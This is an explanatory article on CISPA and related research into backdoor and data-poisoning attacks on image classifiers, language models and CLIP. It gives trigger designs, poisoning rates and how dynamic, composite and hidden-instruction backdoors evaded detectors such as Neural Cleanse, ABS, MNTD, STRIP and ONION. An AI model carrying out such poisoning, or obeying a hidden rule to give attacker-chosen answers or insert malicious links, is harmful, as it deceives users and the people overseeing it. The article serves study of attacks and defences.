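# CISPA research on backdoor and data poisoning attacks against neural networks

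## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and what did CISPA researchers set out to test?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called a trigger, such as a patch of pixels in a picture or a particular word in a sentence. The network behaves as its owner expects on every other input. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Someone with enough access can also tamper with the training process or with the network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output.

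Since 2020, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, have studied such attacks. Their best-known paper on the subject, *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), by Ahmed Salem, Rui Wen and colleagues, tested whether a backdoor still works and escapes detection when the trigger's pattern and position vary. Later papers tested whether the attacks also work on language models and image-text models, and whether someone who downloads a model can tell that it has a backdoor.

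### How a network learns two rules at once

Much of the early work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and assigns a probability to each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. The network learns to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign from labeled examples, not from rules written by a person. During training, an algorithm runs the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the network usually labels new photographs correctly too.

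This procedure does not check whether labels are correct. Suppose an attacker adds a small white square to some of the training photographs and labels them all "speed limit" (the target label, meaning the wrong answer the attacker wants). The network can lower its total loss most by learning to answer "speed limit" when the square is present while still classifying the untouched photographs correctly. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce both behaviours. How much the false examples affect the network depends partly on the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has changed or added.

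Salem, Wen and colleagues write the act of adding a trigger to an image as a formula:

x_bd = t·κ + x·(1 − κ)

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger and x_bd is the backdoored image. The mask κ (the Greek letter kappa) is a grid of the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the trigger goes and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Take a grey image of only four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a trigger that consists of one white pixel in the bottom right corner:

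| Pixel | x | t | κ | t·κ + x·(1 − κ) | x_bd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0·0 + 0.2·1 | 0.2 |
| Top right | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0·0 + 0.6·1 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0·0 + 0.4·1 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1·1 + 0.1·0 | 1.0 |

The trigger replaces the value of the fourth pixel and leaves the other three unchanged. To poison the training data, the attacker stores x_bd with the target label instead of the true one. To use the backdoor later, the attacker adds the same trigger to any new image.

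### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its experiments used handwritten digits and road signs, and each backdoored network had one trigger with a fixed appearance and a fixed position on the digit or sign. On digits, the trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images from that dataset. On road signs, it was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a sticky note. The CISPA team's dynamic backdoor paper illustrates the attack with a fixed white square in the top left corner of an image, which differs from the original triggers but fairly represents their fixed appearance and position.

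Gu and colleagues ran 90 attacks on digits with the single-pixel trigger, one for each way of making a network mistake one digit for another. On clean digits, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On triggered digits, they gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time. The road-sign networks labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. The team also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

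*BadNets* also suggests where a backdoor sits in a network. An attacker who could change the architecture would add a separate network to detect the trigger and connect it to the output. But the user normally fixes the architecture, so the same weights have to detect the trigger and do the real task. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed to respond specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign network, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that detect visual features) became active only when the trigger was present.

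### Neighbouring attacks

Poisoning does not need a trigger. CISPA's *How attackers can hijack machine learning models* (2022), a news article about Salem's work, gives the example of an apple labelled as a banana. Enough such labels make the model worse in general, so the owner is likely to notice, whereas a backdoor does not affect ordinary performance.

Some poisoning falls between the two. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, trained models that did their owner's task and also a different task chosen by the attacker. In one experiment, a model for classifying pictures of faces also classified handwritten digits with above 99% accuracy, with no loss of accuracy on the faces. The attacker first passes each digit through a separate network that makes it look like one of the owner's pictures while keeping the features that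 identify the digit. The attack uses no fixed patch or word, but Salem and colleagues want the hijacked model to do badly on undisguised digits, so the disguise acts partly as a trigger. They treat a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the extra task is to give triggered inputs one particular label.

Adversarial examples are different from backdoors. They are inputs that someone alters after training, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained network gets them wrong. The attacker has to find a weakness that the network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker picks the signal in advance and trains the network to respond to it. NIST, the US standards agency, also lists "evasion" and poisoning as different categories in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which the OECD summarises. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved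 the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks ordinarily recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs specially.

In the backdoor literature, "backdoor" nearly always implies a trigger in the input. The CISPA paper *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Salem, Backes and Zhang, leaves the input unchanged and places the signal inside the network. The attack uses dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The attacker trains the model to predict a target label when a particular set of neurons is off, and the backdoor activates when dropout happens to switch off the same neurons at prediction time. The attacker can set how often this happens through the dropout rate, but can't choose which query activates the backdoor.

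### Three kinds of attacker

A threat model defines what the attacker can see and change, and an attack that works under one may be impossible under another. Three threat models recur in the CISPA work.

**The attacker only adds training data.** This is possible in any project that collects examples from many sources, and in federated learning, in which several parties train one model together. Salem and colleagues assume only this ability for hijacking. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on text models, assumes a somewhat more powerful attacker, who creates the whole poisoned dataset and sets the poisoning rate but does not control the training or know the network's architecture.

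**The attacker controls the whole training run.** Training is expensive, so people pay others to do it. In *BadNets*, the user sends the trainer a description of the network, keeps back some labelled examples, and accepts the trained network if its accuracy on them reaches a set level. The trainer can poison the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or set weights by hand. Salem, Wen and colleagues consider both this kind of attacker and one who only poisons the data.

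**The attacker supplies a finished model or part of one.** In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) assume an untrustworthy company that offers or open-sources a language model suited to its intended users' tasks. Such a supplier has also had full control of the training, but the user may train the model further, and the backdoor then has to survive changes the attacker does not make. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of a backdoored network for US road signs on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The backdoor weakened but persisted. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, a gap of about 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for a network that had never been backdoored.

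The part that an attacker supplies can be small. In *BADTV*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied task vectors, which are sets of weight changes that a user adds to a model to give it a new skill. A user may start with a clean model and introduce a backdoor by adding a malicious task vector.

These differences limit what each result shows. If an attack requires control of the training run, its success is not evidence that a stranger could do the same by posting poisoned pictures on the web.

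### The two basic measures

Nearly every experiment in this field measures attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, because nobody will use a model with poor clean accuracy.

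Suppose a company tests a road-sign classifier on 1,000 clean photographs. A network trained without a backdoor classifies 920 correctly (92.0%), and a backdoored one classifies 918 correctly (91.8%). Two training runs without a backdoor might differ by that much. Suppose someone then stamps the trigger onto 1,000 photographs, none of which shows a speed limit, and the backdoored network classifies 985 of them as speed limits. Its attack success rate is 98.5%, but the company's test did not reveal the backdoor. If one photograph in the test set had carried the trigger by accident, it would have added only one mistake.

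High accuracy on clean inputs cannot rule out a backdoor, however large the test set, because the backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. A tester also cannot try every possible trigger, so any practical detector needs a shortcut. A patch of three by three pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible patterns even in one known position, and the tester would not know the patch's size or position.

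Average accuracy can also hide smaller signs of tampering. In the *BadNets* experiments, the network with the bomb trigger averaged 87.1% accuracy on clean road signs, fairly close to the 90.0% of a network trained without a backdoor. But on clean speed-limit signs, its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the other network. A careful buyer might have noticed this gap, but only with a backdoor-free network for comparison, which buyers rarely have.

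Definitions also vary slightly between papers, so small differences in their results mean little. For the second measure, Chen and colleagues give a formula for how often the backdoored model agrees with a clean reference model, right or wrong, while Huang and colleagues use ordinary test accuracy. If a test covers ten equally common labels and includes images that already belong to the target label, even a perfect model with no backdoor has an attack success rate of 10%.

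### The researchers and their papers

Ahmed Salem, Rui Wen, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang each co-wrote many of the early papers. Backes is CISPA's founding director and chief executive. Zhang came to CISPA in 2017 as a postdoctoral researcher with Backes and, according to CISPA, has been on its faculty since 2020. Salem did a doctorate there and moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge in February 2022. The final version of the dynamic backdoor paper, from March 2022, lists Salem's affiliation as Microsoft Research. A 2020 workshop version lists CISPA for every author except Shiqing Ma, of Rutgers University.

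"CISPA research" is a loose label, since many of the papers are joint work with other institutions. *BadNL* involved Peking University and Rutgers, and its lead author, Xiaoyi Chen, did the work while visiting CISPA. Huang and colleagues worked with Xi'an Jiaotong University and the company NetApp. *BADTV* has nine authors, of whom only Zhang is at CISPA; the others are in Taiwan, Japan and California.

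The list below gives the main papers, dated by first appearance unless a conference is named. Some entries come from Zhang's own publication list.

- March 2020: the dynamic backdoor paper, which appeared at the EuroS&P security conference in 2022.
- June 2020: *BadNL*, on text classifiers and machine translation.
- October 2020: the triggerless backdoor.
- November 2021: model hijacking.
- September 2022: *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), by Ziqing Yang, Xinlei He and colleagues, on models that link images with text.
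- October 2023: composite backdoors in large language models.
- 2024: *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, at USENIX Security, and *BadMerging*, on models that users combine from several others, at the CCS conference.
- January 2025: *BADTV*, which CISPA lists for CCS 2026.
- August 2026: *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), at USENIX Security, on testing a model for backdoors without any clean example data.

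## Why did changing the trigger defeat detectors built for fixed ones?

By early 2020, several research groups had published detectors for backdoors with fixed triggers like those in *BadNets*. If the trigger is fixed, a defender who obtains one triggered image can cut out the patch, stamp it on correctly labelled images and retrain the network to ignore it. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* tested triggers whose pattern and position change from image to image. The results differed considerably between detectors. The researchers also backdoored every label instead of one, and this second change affected the results too.

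### Three ways to vary a trigger

The simplest method, Random Backdoor, fills a small square with random pixel values and stamps it on the image at a position drawn from a list. Each poisoned image gets a new square, so the network has to learn to respond to such squares in general.

An attack with one target label needs nothing more, but with several, the network needs a cue for which wrong answer to give. The same random square could appear for any label, so the cue has to be its position. Salem, Wen and colleagues therefore divide the image into separate regions, one for each label, and move the trigger up and down within its region. A noisy square at the top left of a digit might make the network answer "0", and an identical square further right might make it answer "1". If the regions overlapped, the training data could give different labels to the same trigger in the same position.

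The second method, the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), replaces the random drawing with a generator, a small network that turns a list of random numbers into a trigger. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. Errors on both clean and triggered images adjust the classifier, but only errors on triggered images adjust the generator, which gradually produces patterns that are easy for the classifier to learn. This training does not reward variety, and on handwritten digits the triggers looked much alike until the researchers added more randomness to the generator. BaN also needs separate regions for different target labels, because the generator does not take the target label as input.

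The third method, conditional BaN (c-BaN), supplies that information by giving the generator the target label as a second input. The pattern itself then indicates which label the classifier should output, so a trigger for any label can go in any position on the list.

The team tested the methods on MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, scaled to 64 by 64 pixels and sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth). Attack success was close to 100% throughout, even with every label as a target. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92% for Random Backdoor and c-BaN and 92.1% for BaN, against 92.4% for a network without a backdoor. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. On CelebA, Random Backdoor and BaN with all labels as targets scored about two points above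 the clean network, which reached only about 70%. The researchers think the triggers slightly reduced overfitting.

### Detectors that examine the model

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues look for backdoors by computing, for each label, the smallest patch that would make the classifier assign that label to images of every other class. A backdoored label needs a patch no bigger than the trigger, while other labels need a large one. If nine labels of a digit classifier need about 80 changed pixels each and the tenth needs 9, the test flags the tenth. But if all ten need 9, none of them is unusual, so the test flags none of them.

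Wang and colleagues assumed that most labels would be clean, because an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model is more likely to be caught. Salem, Wen and colleagues gave every label a backdoor. Neural Cleanse classified all their models as clean on all three datasets, and in several cases it rated a backdoored model less suspicious than the clean one. Salem, Wen and colleagues credit both the changing triggers and the number of backdoored labels, but their experiment does not separate the two effects.

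The *Neural Cleanse* paper contains evidence that the number of backdoored labels alone could have been enough to defeat the detector. With fixed triggers, the method could detect at most 3 backdoored labels out of 10 on MNIST, and it struggled with more than 8 on a set of 43 road signs. Varying the trigger's position for a single label caused less trouble. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different places, all with the same target label. One run found only one of them, but three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. Even when there were too many backdoored labels for the automatic alarm, the method still reconstructed each fixed trigger correctly, and a person who looked at the reconstructions could have noticed the triggers.

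*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) instead raises the activation of one neuron at a time and checks whether the score of a particular label jumps regardless of the input. If it does, ABS tries to reconstruct a trigger from that neuron. ABS detected over 90% of backdoored models in most of its original tests, but it assumed that each target label has one trigger, that the trigger works on any image, and that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the label's score. Liu and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might break these assumptions. ABS found none of the dynamic backdoors. This is probably better evidence that variation matters, because ABS does not need one label to stand out from the rest. However, the result covers only CIFAR-10, the one dataset that the published version of ABS supported.

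The abstract of the dynamic backdoor paper also lists MNTD among the defences that the attacks bypass, but the results support this only in part. Xiaojun Xu and colleagues introduced MNTD in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). The method involves training many small example models, some clean and some with various backdoors, and then training another network, the meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart from their outputs on a set of probe inputs. It relies on new backdoors leaving traces similar to those in the examples, and Xu and colleagues report that it generalises well to attacks it was not trained on.

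Salem, Wen and colleagues trained 50 MNTD meta-classifiers and applied them to their CIFAR-10 models. The average suspicion score was 67.08 for a fixed-trigger backdoor but only 3.05 for Random Backdoor, 0.54 for BaN and 1.47 for c-BaN. Those lower scores were still often above the default detection threshold, and 98%, 74% and 98% of the meta-classifiers, respectively, identified the three models as backdoored. The unmodified attacks therefore made the models look much less suspicious but did not bypass MNTD. Detection fell to 2% only after the researchers adapted c-BaN to MNTD. The detector's practical usefulness also depends on how often it flags clean models, which the paper does not report for this test. The paper also reports no trial against the hardened version of MNTD that Xu and colleagues designed for attackers who adapt.

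### Detectors that examine each input

Some defences run while the model is in use and check or clean every incoming image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the image with several others and compares the predictions. The prediction for a clean handwritten 8 changes to 5, 3 or 0 depending on the digit laid over it. If the 8 has a trigger with target label 7, the prediction stays at 7 whichever digit is added. STRIP uses entropy to measure how much the predictions vary, and flags images with unusually low entropy. In the original tests, it missed under 1% of triggered images overall while wrongly rejecting 1% of clean ones.

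STRIP depends on a trigger strong enough to override whatever else is in the picture, but the network can have more than one such trigger. Gao and colleagues planted ten different triggers in one network, first with a different target for each and then with the same target for all, and STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered images. So there was little reason to expect that variety alone would defeat it.

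Before testing STRIP against c-BaN, Salem, Wen and colleagues halved the strength of the trigger patterns so that blending would disturb them more. On MNIST they also moved the triggers to the middle of the image, where they overlapped the digit. For some target labels, the entropies of clean and triggered images then overlapped, and no threshold could separate them without also rejecting many clean images. The researchers don't claim this result for the other labels. They point out that an attacker whose image is rejected can try again with a new trigger. That would work only if the system allows repeated attempts.

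*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes possible triggers from images without first deciding whether the images are suspicious. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. Februus cuts out the most influential region, and another network paints in what was probably behind it. The approach suits triggers that work on any image and dominate the decision. In the original experiments, it cut the success rate of fixed triggers from 100% to nearly zero.

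On CIFAR-10, Februus reduced the success rate of dynamic backdoor attacks only to 80.5% for Random Backdoor, 81.7% for BaN and 72% for c-BaN, compared with 0.25% for a fixed trigger. This is the paper's clearest difference between fixed and changing triggers, but it is hard to explain. Grad-CAM maps by Salem, Wen and colleagues show the backdoored models concentrating on the dynamic triggers, so Februus should have been able to locate them. The problem may be how much of the image Februus removed, a setting that Doan and colleagues say defenders should adjust to the task. Salem, Wen and colleagues had to use ready-made Februus models because the training code was not yet public.

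### Triggers that work on only one image

A competing attack helps to show which kind of variation matters. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, also train a generator together with the classifier, but their generator takes the image itself as input and makes a trigger for that image alone. During training, 10% of the images carry their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label, so the network learns to ignore mismatched triggers. A further term in the loss discourages the generator from repeating itself:

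L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here x and x′ are two images, and g(x) and g(x′) are their triggers. The value is large when different images get similar triggers, and training reduces it.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and road signs, triggers matched to their image succeeded more than 99% of the time. When a picture carried a trigger from another image, the networks still labeled it correctly 88% to 97% of the time. Neither Neural Cleanse nor STRIP detected the attack. These tests used only one target label, so having many backdoored labels cannot explain why Neural Cleanse missed it.

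Nguyen and Tran then left out the training on mismatched triggers. Each image still got its own trigger, but the triggers now worked on other images too. Neural Cleanse caught this version easily, with an anomaly score of 9.43, where anything above 2 counts as suspicious. Making the triggers look different was not enough to evade Neural Cleanse, because it searches for any small pattern that works on every image.

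The triggers of Salem, Wen and colleagues work on every image, so Neural Cleanse might well have detected a dynamic backdoor with a single target label, but they report no such test. Nguyen and Tran also ran Grad-CAM on a road-sign model with one of these earlier dynamic backdoors, and the heat map clearly showed the trigger. For their own attack, the heat map spread across the picture.

Tying the trigger to the image has disadvantages for the attacker. Nguyen and Tran need full control of training, and their patterns are scattered over the whole picture. Salem, Wen and colleagues argue that someone could print their square triggers and stick them on real objects, although they report no physical trial. Their method can also make many triggers for one image, so a defender who captures one has not blocked the rest. Gao and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker willing to use a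 separate trigger for each input might find adversarial examples easier.

Doan, Lao and Li (2022) later combined the two designs in *Marksman Backdoor*. Their generator took both the image and the desired label and produced faint triggers that could make the model assign an image to any class the attacker chose. They present this free choice of label as new, though c-BaN already offered it.

### What the attack requires

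The "random places" came from a short list of positions. Most of the experiments used four, and c-BaN worked equally well with 8 or 16. When the researchers let the trigger appear anywhere in the image, performance dropped significantly on both clean and triggered images. On MNIST, the attack needed a 5×5-pixel trigger for complete success, and smaller triggers also reduced accuracy on clean images. All of these results come from small images with at most ten classes, and they may not carry over to commercial systems that use large photographs and many more labels.

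The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. When the team trained c-BaN and an MNIST classifier together, they needed a poisoning rate of 30% for full success. Gao and colleagues planted a fixed trigger on the same kind of digits with a 99.86% success rate by poisoning only 600 of 50,000 images, or 1.2%. Someone who runs the training could reach a 30% rate without much difficulty, but an outsider would struggle to.

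An attacker can also use these methods without controlling the training. Random Backdoor never requires that control, and the other two methods can use a generator that the attacker has trained beforehand on other data. Salem, Wen and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, used them to poison MNIST, and reached 100% success with a poisoning rate of about 10%. At that rate, about 6,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits would have visible squares, and most of those would have wrong labels, so a curator who looked through a sample would probably notice.

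### Cleaning the input

Salem, Wen and colleagues also tried defences of their own. The first passes every image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on clean pictures, it reproduces an unfamiliar patch badly. On MNIST, this stopped c-BaN and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures contain much more detail, the attack's success rate fell by only 25 points, while clean accuracy fell by 4.8.

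They then tried simple changes to CIFAR-10 images just before classification: flipping them, shrinking them to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarging them again, or adding a black border and randomly cropping back to the original size. In this test, Random Backdoor used one target label and c-BaN used all ten.

| Change to the image | Attack success, Random Backdoor | Attack success, c-BaN | Loss of clean accuracy |
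|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 93.4% | 88.6% | Not significant |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 57.4% | 66.5% | 15.4 points (Random), 15.9 points (c-BaN) |
| Random cropping | 89.2% | 73.2% | 0.25 points (Random), 0.7 points (c-BaN) |

Resizing weakened the attacks most, but it lowered accuracy by 15 points and still let more than half the triggered images through, a trade-off few owners would accept. Cropping lowered accuracy much less and reduced c-BaN's success rate by about a quarter. Including the same changes in the classifier's training made little difference.

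### A backdoor with nothing in the input

None of this cleaning helps against the triggerless backdoor in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, which activates when dropout randomly switches off neurons that the attacker chose during training. In the main experiment, Salem, Backes and Zhang used a single neuron and a dropout rate of 0.1% at prediction time. They report a success rate of nearly 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, while clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points. But they count an attack as successful if the target label appears at least once in 5,000 queries with the same image. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 46% after 500 queries and 92% after 2,500, close to the 39% and 92% expected if each query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of activating the backdoor (1 − 0.999ⁿ). A higher dropout rate activates the backdoor sooner but makes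 the model's ordinary answers less consistent. The researchers argue that detectors which search for triggers cannot find this backdoor, though they did not test any against it. The attack also requires dropout to stay on after training, but developers normally switch it off then, which disables the backdoor.

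## Do the attacks work on language models and image-text models?

Backdoors also work on models that process text, but triggers are harder to hide in text because a small edit can change its meaning. Adding one letter can turn "not" into "knot" and remove the negation from a sentence, while a white square in the corner of a photograph of a stop sign leaves the sign intact.

### Early attacks on text classifiers

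In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues tried triggers of three sizes. Character triggers change the spelling of a word or add control characters that are invisible on screen but still part of the model's input. Word triggers insert or substitute a single word, which can be fixed or chosen to suit its context. Sentence triggers add a neutral sentence or put an existing one into an unusual tense. At a poisoning rate of 3%, character triggers succeeded 98.9% of the time on SST-5, a dataset of one-sentence reviews in five classes from very negative to very positive. Clean accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points.

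These triggers worked best when they were rare in ordinary text. The future perfect continuous ("will have been managing") activated the backdoor almost every time. The present perfect occurs in 44% of the IMDB film reviews used in the experiments, and with that tense as the trigger, both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean text fell by about ten points. However, readers are more likely to notice rare wording.

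### A trigger split between two places

The composite backdoor attack by Huang and colleagues uses two common words as its trigger instead of rare ones. Each prompt has an instruction that describes the task and an input that contains the text to work on. The attacker puts one trigger word in each part, and the backdoor should activate only when both words are in the right place. In the main experiment, the model classifies a message as one of six emotions, and the target label is "joy".

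Training only on examples with both keys does not produce this behaviour, because a model can get all those examples right by responding to just one key. With a poisoning rate of 10%, LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights, wrongly answered "joy" to 99.96% of prompts that contained only the input key. The instruction key alone had almost no effect. The result was in practice an ordinary backdoor with one common trigger word, which normal users would set off by accident.

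Huang and colleagues therefore added "negative" examples, which contain part of the trigger and keep the correct answer. Two sets, each with a single key in its proper place, cut false activations by single keys to below 3%. But the backdoor still often activated when both keys were present in the wrong arrangement. The model answered "joy" to 44% of prompts with both keys in the instruction and 23% of those with both in the input. The researchers added three more negative sets to cover these two arrangements and the one with the keys swapped.

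With all five sets and 3% "positive" examples (those with the full trigger and the target label), the attack on LLaMA-7B succeeded 100% of the time. Seven incomplete or misplaced versions of the trigger falsely activated the backdoor at most 2.06% of the time. This is no worse than chance error, since a model without the backdoor wrongly answered "joy" to 2.2–3.0% of the same prompts. Accuracy on clean inputs was 93.0% with the backdoor and 92.0% without it.

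The 3% figure understates how much data the attacker alters. The training set had 16,000 messages, so 3% is 480. The five negative sets are each the same size, so the total is 6 × 480 = 2,880 altered examples, or 18% of the original set. Each negative set uses one of the seven incomplete triggers, and the other two triggers appeared only in testing. At most 480 of the altered examples have a wrong answer, so checking labels would reveal only a small part of the tampering. However, nobody else sees the data, because the attacker runs the training.

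The attack also worked on hate-speech detection and on general instructions, where the backdoored model added a sentence with a malicious link to its answer. At 10% positive examples, the attack had a success rate near 100% and a false activation rate near zero on all three text tasks, in five models of 6 to 7 billion weights.

Splitting the trigger makes it harder to detect, but only for some filters. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. On the emotion messages, two keys in the input raised its perplexity by about 1,294, and one key raised it by 572. A filter that checks the instruction and the input separately therefore gets a weaker signal from a split trigger. The advantage mostly disappeared over the whole prompt, where the split trigger raised perplexity by 27, compared with 31 for two keys in the instruction and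 22 for two in the input. ONION, a defence that removes words with an unusually large effect on perplexity, caught none of the instruction keys and 12.1% of the input keys.

Huang and colleagues then tested the attack on language models that also take images. One key was a small red patch in the centre of the image, and the other was a common word in the question about it. When positive examples equalled 10% of the original data, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on both models and both datasets. False activation stayed below 10%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1.2 points. This task needs only two negative sets, so the altered examples equalled 30% of the original data.

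The red patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but at low poisoning rates the word alone sometimes did so in more than 60% of cases. Huang and colleagues suspect that a meaningful word gives a language model a stronger signal than a plain red square does. STRIP, the detector that blends images, caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs when it was set to reject 10% of clean ones, because the question often determines the answer whatever the picture shows.

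### Poisoned captions

Some image-text models encode images and text rather than generate answers. OpenAI's CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers representing the content. An image search engine can encode a user's query and return the pictures with the most similar numbers.

CLIP learns from pictures and their captions through contrastive training. The algorithm takes a batch of pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each image becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to all the others. In simplified form, it minimises this loss:

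L = −Σᵢ s(xᵢ, tᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ s(xᵢ, tⱼ)

xᵢ is an image, tᵢ is its caption, and s is cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. For a batch of 128 image-caption pairs, training raises the similarity of the 128 matching pairs and lowers it for the 128² − 128 = 16,256 mismatched combinations.

The training algorithm cannot detect whether a caption describes its picture. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues added photographs of aeroplanes with captions about sheep to the training data. The attack needs no inserted trigger. Any query about sheep or lambs can return aeroplanes, even one that was not in the training data.

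The attacker in this study can only add data, for instance by posting captioned pictures online, and does not know the model's architecture. The team tested three goals: linking one class of captions to a single picture, linking it to a whole class of pictures, and making two such links between classes at once. They poisoned the fine-tuning of an already trained CLIP model on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-PASCAL and COCO. The table gives the share of test captions for which a target picture appeared among the first ten results.

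| Goal | Dataset | Captions and target pictures | Poisoning rate | Poisoned model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep to one aeroplane | 0.08% | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| One picture | COCO | Boats to one dog | 0.24% | 78.4% | 3.6% |
| One class | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep to aeroplanes | 0.08% | 93.6% | 20.0% |
| One class | COCO | Boats to dogs | 0.24% | 51.6% | 11.6% |
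| Two classes | Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep to aeroplanes | 0.16% in total | 97.6% | 21.6% |
| Two classes | Flickr-PASCAL | Sofas to birds | 0.16% in total | 55.2% | 20.8% |
| Two classes | COCO | Boats to dogs | 0.52% in total | 60.4% | 12.0% |
| Two classes | COCO | Zebras to trains | 0.52% in total | 51.6% | 3.2% |

The poisoned models were about as good at ordinary searches as unpoisoned ones. On COCO, the attack changed the first page of results more than the top result. When the attack aimed to link boats to dogs, an image of a dog ranked first for only 1.2% of boat captions, slightly less often than in the baseline.

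Yang, He and colleagues also compared how much poisoning affects the two encoders, with mixed results. Poisoning changed the image encoder's output more than the text encoder's in the main comparison, and again after they balanced the data to have one caption per image. But when they repeated the experiment five times on Flickr-PASCAL, the text encoder's output changed more, with an average cosine distance of 0.103 against 0.094, a statistically significant difference.

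They then poisoned one encoder at a time, keeping the other frozen. Over five runs, poisoning only the text encoder ranked an aeroplane first for 25% of sheep captions, compared with 13% for the image encoder. The highest-ranked aeroplane had a better average position when they poisoned only the image encoder (2.8, compared with 3.8 for the text encoder). The attack works through either encoder alone, so protecting only one would not prevent it.

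Both defences the team tested worked well. One uses a separate CLIP model to filter the training data, discarding pairs whose caption and picture are too dissimilar. Clean pairs had cosine distances of around 0.75 and poisoned pairs around 0.85, so the team set the limit at 0.80. The highest-ranked aeroplane then fell from an average position of 2 to 50, almost exactly its position without poisoning. An attacker might get past this filter with less obvious mismatches than sheep and aeroplanes, but the team did not test that.

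The other defence fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean captioned pictures, and it works without the owner knowing the attacker's goal. After 50 training steps, or 6,400 pairs, the share of sheep captions with an aeroplane in the first ten results fell from 93.6% to 3.2%. The result depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. At the highest setting, the share was still 47% after five passes through the clean data.

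### Hidden instructions and hidden tasks

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a chatbot without training anything. Services such as OpenAI's GPTs let people customise a language model by writing instructions that later users cannot see. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) added a hidden rule that told the model to give a chosen answer when the input contained a certain word, sentence structure or topic. The model's weights are unchanged, so removing the instructions removes the backdoor. When the trigger was a word, the attack succeeded every time on spam detection with all six models tested. Models that follow instructions better were generally more vulnerable. On a summarising task, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku followed the hidden rule every time, while three smaller open models did so in 28% to 63% of cases. However, the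 platform can read the instructions and check them for such rules. When the team added the rule to 198 real prompts, GPT-4 found it in all of them, but it also wrongly flagged 7.7% of clean prompts. In a small test in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the newer GPT-5.4 recognised all three types of rule without a false alarm.

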